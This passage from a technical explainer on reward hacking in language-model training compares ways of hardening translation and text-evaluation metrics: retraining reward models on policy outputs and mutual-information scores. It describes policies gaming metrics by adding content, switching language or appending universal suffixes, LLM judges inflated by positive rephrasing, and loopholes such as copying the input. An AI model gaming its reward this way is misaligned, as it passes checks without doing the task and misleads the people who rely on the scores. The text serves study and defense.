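The largest gain was on empty translations, which the untreated metric scored in a way that hardly separated them from real ones. Results on missing punctuation got slightly worse both with and without a reference. The percentages fit a test of 153 examples, so the drop without a reference amounts to seven sentences. The researchers also trained each version only once, so the drop may be due to chance.

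Ordinary benchmark results would not have shown any of this. Given two English-to-German translations that people had rated, the version without artificial examples picked the better one 60.8% of the time, and the version with them did so 61.1% of the time.

This kind of training fixes only the seven types of failure on the list. In *Mending the Holes*, the policy trained with MetricX-24 as its reward wrote in the wrong language, paraphrased the source and added content, and none of the seven types covers these failures.

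### Rating what the policy writes now

Developers can collect new human ratings of the policy's latest outputs and retrain the metric on them, so they don't have to guess the failures in advance. These outputs can make a flaw easy to find. The Sudoku grids ending in 7, for example, were rare in the metric's data but became common once the policy learned to exploit them. The new labels have to be correct, because if annotators repeat the mistake that caused the flaw, more ratings will only reinforce it.

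*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested several rounds of retraining on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but the gains in performance shrank too, as Gao and colleagues' formula had predicted. Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was reliable, whereas other ways of initialising it often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Fixing a metric may therefore not be enough to fix a policy that has already exploited it.

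New human ratings in every round are expensive, so *RIVAL* replaces the raters with a stronger translation model. For translating colloquial Chinese video subtitles into English, GPT-4o supplied "strong" translations and Qwen2.5-7B supplied "weak" ones. A 72-billion-parameter reward model learned to score the strong ones higher.

This reward model was right 99.5% of the time, but it failed as a reward. Qwen learned to add content that wasn't in the source, even as its reward rose throughout GRPO training, and it ended up worse than a copy trained only to imitate GPT-4o. The reward model could reach such high accuracy by recognising style, because all the weak translations came from one model and all the strong ones from another.

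The remedy is to update the reward model $r$ and the translator $\pi$ in turn, as opponents in a game:

$$\min_{r}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_\pi)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{strong}})\big]$$

Here $y_\pi$ is the translator's current output for source $x$. Each round, the translator retranslates the source texts, and the researchers drop pairs in which its output is already close to the strong translation. The reward model learns to tell apart the two translations in each remaining pair, with some outputs from earlier rounds mixed in. It then stays fixed while the translator trains against it. The paper's formula also penalizes KL divergence from the starting model, but the experiments set that penalty to zero.

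On standard WMT data, the researchers also tried adding a second output to the reward model and training it to predict a translation's BLEU score without seeing the reference. The table shows the results. GPT-4o graded the subtitles from 1 to 4, and the last row is for the model that imitated the strong translations.

| Version | Subtitles: GPT-4o's grade | Subtitles: CometKiwi | English to Chinese: BLEU, preference reward only | English to Chinese: BLEU, with BLEU prediction |
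|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.13 | 64.03 | 31.50 | 31.50 |
| Round 1 | 3.26 | 65.22 | 33.34 | 34.76 |
| Round 2 | 3.68 | 66.27 | 31.74 | 38.62 |
| Round 3 | 3.53 | 66.49 | 30.14 | 39.39 |
| Imitation | 3.46 | 65.89 | 38.77 | 38.77 |

The second round overtook imitation on subtitles, which is good evidence that updating the reward model helped. In the third round GPT-4o's grade fell while CometKiwi still rose slightly, so updating the reward model didn't make it safe to continue training indefinitely. With the preference reward alone, BLEU on the WMT data fell after the first round, and adding the BLEU prediction to the reward reversed the fall. CometKiwi also finished a little higher with the BLEU prediction (72.60 against 71.91), so the gain wasn't limited to BLEU.

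GPT-4o is not a neutral grader here, because it wrote the translations that the reward model favoured and used them as references when grading. Three people also rated a sample of the subtitles, and the researchers report that these ratings were close to GPT-4o's.

### A score that empty edits cannot raise

Retraining always comes after the policy has found a flaw. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, study metrics meant to remove the incentive itself. These metrics estimate mutual information, a measure of how much one text reveals about another. One version of it is

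$$I(X;Y) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x,y}\big|\,p(x,y) - p(x)\,p(y)\,\big|$$

$X$ is the text being tested and $Y$ is a reference written independently for the same task. The joint probability $p(x,y)$ is how often the texts $x$ and $y$ occur together on the same task, and $p(x)\,p(y)$ is how often they would occur together if they came from unrelated tasks. If the text gives no information about the reference, the two are equal and the mutual information is zero.

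Suppose there are two equally common tasks, reviewing a good phone and reviewing a bad one, and two possible reviews, "praise" and "complaint". The writer under test gives the right review 80% of the time and the reference writer 90% of the time.

| Review under test | Reference | Same task | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| praise | praise | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| praise | complaint | 0.13 | 0.25 |
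| complaint | praise | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| complaint | complaint | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Every row differs by 0.12, so the mutual information is $\frac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 0.12 = 0.24$.

Suppose someone rewrites the finished reviews without seeing the phone or the reference. If they replace every review with "praise", the mutual information falls to 0. If they turn half the complaints into praise, it falls to 0.12. If they delete the full stop from every review, it stays at 0.24, because a reader can still tell the two reviews apart.

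No rewriting of this kind can raise it. This result is the data-processing inequality: if $X'$ is a rewrite of $X$ made without further access to $Y$, then

$$I(X';Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

The proof is short for this version of mutual information. Let $K(x' \mid x)$ be the probability that the rewriter turns $x$ into $x'$. Because the rewriter sees only $x$,

$$p(x',y) - p(x')\,p(y) = \sum_x K(x' \mid x)\,\big[\,p(x,y) - p(x)\,p(y)\,\big]$$

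The absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values. Adding up over all $x'$ and $y$ therefore gives

$$\sum_{x',y}\big|p(x',y) - p(x')p(y)\big| \;\le\; \sum_{x,y}\big|p(x,y) - p(x)p(y)\big|\,\sum_{x'}K(x' \mid x)$$

The last sum is 1, since every text turns into something, and halving both sides gives the inequality. The inequality also holds for Shannon's better-known version of mutual information, which averages $\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)p(y)}$.

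The inequality rules out gains, but a harmful edit may still leave the score unchanged. A rewriter who always reverses the verdict also leaves the mutual information at 0.24, because anyone who knows this can reverse the verdict back. For the same reason, the ideal score would not penalise a good translation into the wrong language.

### Four choices that make a metric

Nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts, so a real metric has to estimate them. Xu and colleagues describe each such metric by four choices:

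- **Information measure.** The version defined above, which goes by the name of total variation, or Shannon's.
- **Estimation method.** A direct method estimates the ratio $\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)p(y)}$ itself. A variational method uses a critic, a function that scores pairs of texts, and compares its scores on matched and unmatched pairs. For total variation, the critic only has to judge whether the ratio is above 1, meaning that the two texts look more like a matched pair than an unmatched one.
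- **Representation.** The metric can work on tokens, on separate statements or on the whole text.
- **Prediction mechanism.** The estimates can come from a language model's token probabilities or from its answers to a prompt.

Token probabilities only make sense with tokens, which leaves 12 combinations. Earlier researchers had proposed three of them.

GEM scores a text by $\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$, which is how much the text $x$ raises the log-probability that a language model assigns to the reference $y$. The second term doesn't depend on $x$, so only the first matters when several answers to the same prompt are compared, as in GRPO. The first term is essentially the half of BARTScore that measures the probability of the reference given the output, and Yan and colleagues' translation model learned universal suffixes when it was trained on that half. Subtracting the second term can't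 prevent this under GRPO, though GEM also standardises the writing style before scoring, which may help.

TVD-MI uses a language model to judge whether a text describes the same item as the right reference, repeats this with an unrelated reference, and subtracts the second answer from the first.

The most successful new combination applies the same subtraction to statements. A language model splits the reference into separate claims and checks which of them the text supports. The score simplifies to

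$$S = \text{share of claims supported in its own reference} - \text{share supported in unrelated references}$$

Suppose a review of a research paper supports three of the five claims in its reference and, on average, 10% of the claims in reviews of other papers. Its score is the difference, $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$. If the reviewer adds the stock remark that more experiments would help, the review supports a fourth claim in the reference but also another 20% of the claims in the other reviews, so the score stays at $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$. Generic praise or criticism doesn't raise the score because it fits every paper.

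### Three tests on seven datasets

The researchers tested the metrics on three collections of peer reviews or peer grading, two of summaries and two of answers to questions. The tests cover three requirements:

- **Agreement with people.** Scores should correlate with human ratings, which four of the datasets include.
- **Lower scores for degraded text.** The six degradations were swapping in an answer to a different task, deleting every other sentence, deleting sentences and having a language model fill the gaps, writing a new text from thin context such as an abstract, compressing the text to about a tenth of its length, and reversing its verdict.
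- **No gain from manipulation.** The six manipulations were rephrasing, adding fixed filler sentences, and making the opinions more positive, more negative, more hedged or more extreme.

Not every edit suits every dataset, so there were 37 degradation tests and 30 manipulation tests. A metric failed a degradation test if its average score did not fall significantly, and failed a manipulation test if its average score rose significantly. The judges also had the reference.

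| Metric | Correlation: peer grading (two sets) | Summaries | Medical answers | Degradation failures (of 37) | Manipulation failures (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (judge) | 0.54, 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (judge) | 0.51, 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (judge) | 0.46, 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini (judge) | 0.49, 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 10 | 26 |
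| GEM | 0.46, 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI | 0.29, 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 15 | 0 |
| Statement metric | 0.20, 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| BERTScore | −0.13, −0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 | – | – |
| ROUGE-L | −0.24, 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.15 | – | – |
| BLEU | −0.33, 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.13 | – | – |

The judges agreed most closely with people but were also the easiest to manipulate. Making reviews more positive raised the average score GPT-4o-mini gave by more than one standard deviation on all three peer-review datasets.

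Most of the judges' failures, 76 in all, came from rephrasing and changes of opinion rather than from empty edits in the strict sense. Filler significantly raised a judge's score in only 7 of 28 tests. Some of the 76 failures may be defensible, because a reorganised review can be easier to read and may reasonably get a higher score.

The paper reports how far the older metrics' scores moved but gives no failure counts for them. Adding filler raised ROUGE-L by 0.48 standard deviations on one peer-grading set, and cutting conference reviews to about a tenth of their length raised BERTScore by 1.33.

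The statement metric has the best record on both kinds of edit. TVD-MI's zero in the last column is much less impressive because it also missed 15 of the 37 degradations.

Xu and colleagues credit the statement metric's design for this robustness, since the metric used Claude Haiku 4.5, the same model that failed 20 manipulation tests as a judge. That comparison shows that the underlying model isn't the cause, but not which part of the design matters, because the researchers didn't run manipulation tests on a metric that checks claims without subtracting the score on unrelated references. Claim-checking alone may explain much of the result.

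The price is weaker agreement with people. On summaries, the statement metric's correlation was less than half of GPT-5-mini's and slightly below BERTScore's.

### Where the guarantee stops

The inequality holds for the true mutual information, but an estimate can violate it. If the average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value for every rewriting, a rewriter can gain at most $2\varepsilon$, up to $\varepsilon$ because the metric underrated the original and up to $\varepsilon$ because it overrates the rewrite. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the gain could reach 0.10, which is large if the true value is 0.24, as in the phone example. The bound must also hold for every rewrite, including the odd texts a policy finds in training, which Xu and colleagues call a strong condition.

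Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, gives a formula that helps explain how an empty edit can still pay. He writes the score from a particular critic as

$$\text{score} = V - \text{regret}$$

where $V$ is the score that the best possible critic would give and the regret is what this critic misses. For a mutual-information score, an empty edit cannot raise $V$. It can reduce the regret, by making the text easier for the critic to process, and then the score rises.

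Something like this probably happened with GEM, whose score rose when a language model rephrased conference reviews. Xu and colleagues suspect that reorganising the reviews made them easier to match with the reference. GEM's score rose by only 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for the score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge.

If developers reoptimise the critic whenever the policy changes, the regret disappears and only $V$ remains. Retraining the critic on current outputs, as *RIVAL* does with its reward model, would therefore keep a mutual-information metric closer to its guarantee, which is a reason to combine the two approaches.

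The guarantee also applies only to the average over many tasks. In the phone example, Shannon's version gives a single review a score of $\log(0.37/0.25) \approx 0.39$ if it agrees with the reference and $\log(0.13/0.25) \approx -0.65$ if it disagrees. Changing one mistaken "complaint" to "praise" therefore raises that review's score by about one point. A rule that changes every complaint lowers the average score, but only because the rewriter can't tell which complaints are mistaken.

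The inequality covers habits that depend only on the finished text, such as dropping full stops or adding a stock phrase, but not a policy that uses the task to write something different. This is the most serious gap for reinforcement learning, because a policy in training has read the prompt and can often use it this way.

Developers often want this, since a better answer should score higher. But suppose the phone reviewer writes only the phone's name instead of a review. The name identifies the task perfectly, so the mutual information with the reference rises from 0.24 to 0.40, the same as for a reviewer whose verdict is always right. In general, copying the input gives the highest mutual information any output can have, because the output and the reference are related only through the task.

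A real metric may catch this, since a bare name supports no claims about the phone. A whole article copied as its own summary would be harder to catch, because it would support nearly every claim in the reference summary and few in unrelated ones. None of the 12 edits tests for copying.

The statement metric also ignores extra content that matches no reference. A summary that adds an invented detail keeps its score unless the detail contradicts one of the claims, so the reward would neither encourage nor discourage a policy from adding such details.

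The statement metric's three failures all came from texts that a language model wrote from little context, such as a question or the opening of a news article. These texts were not rewrites of the original answer, so the inequality doesn't cover them. The judges did worse on such texts. On medical questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them 1.18 standard deviations higher than the originals.

Passing a manipulation test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a metric passes whenever the data are too noisy to show an increase. When the researchers added filler to one set of peer-grading reports, GEM rose by 0.06 standard deviations, give or take 0.05, and failed. The statement metric rose by 0.05, give or take 0.06, and passed. With four times as many reports, the uncertainty would halve and the same rise would count as a failure. Metrics can also fail by chance. With a 5% threshold,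 one or two of 30 tests would fail even if the edits had no effect.

### Has anyone trained a policy on such a metric?

Nobody seems to have published results from training a text generator to maximise a mutual-information score against references. Xu and colleagues leave this to future work. They mention one related case, in which Feng and colleagues trained language models to reason using a signal inspired by peer prediction. Peer prediction scores people's reports by comparing them with other people's when nobody knows the right answer.

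*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that chooses labels for a set of examples so that a language model can predict each label well from all the others. The researchers used this method, with reward modelling and reinforcement learning, in training a version of the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant. Mutual predictability shaped the labels but was not itself the reward. Because predictability alone allows some degenerate solutions, the method also checks that the labels are logically consistent.

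Robertson's method needs no reference and has no estimation error, but it requires extra model runs. The model answers the same task twice. If the two answers are of different types, the score is −1. If they are of the same type, the model answers other tasks until it gives another answer of that type, and the score is the number of tries minus 1. Averaged over many tasks, the score exactly equals a version of the mutual information between the task and the type of answer.

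If one in 1,000 answers to other tasks matches, computing a single score takes about 1,000 further runs on average, which would use a great deal of compute inside a training loop. Without a reference, the score measures only how well an answer identifies its task. A model that answered each prompt with a different code word would get the best possible score, so this score could not serve as the only reward either.
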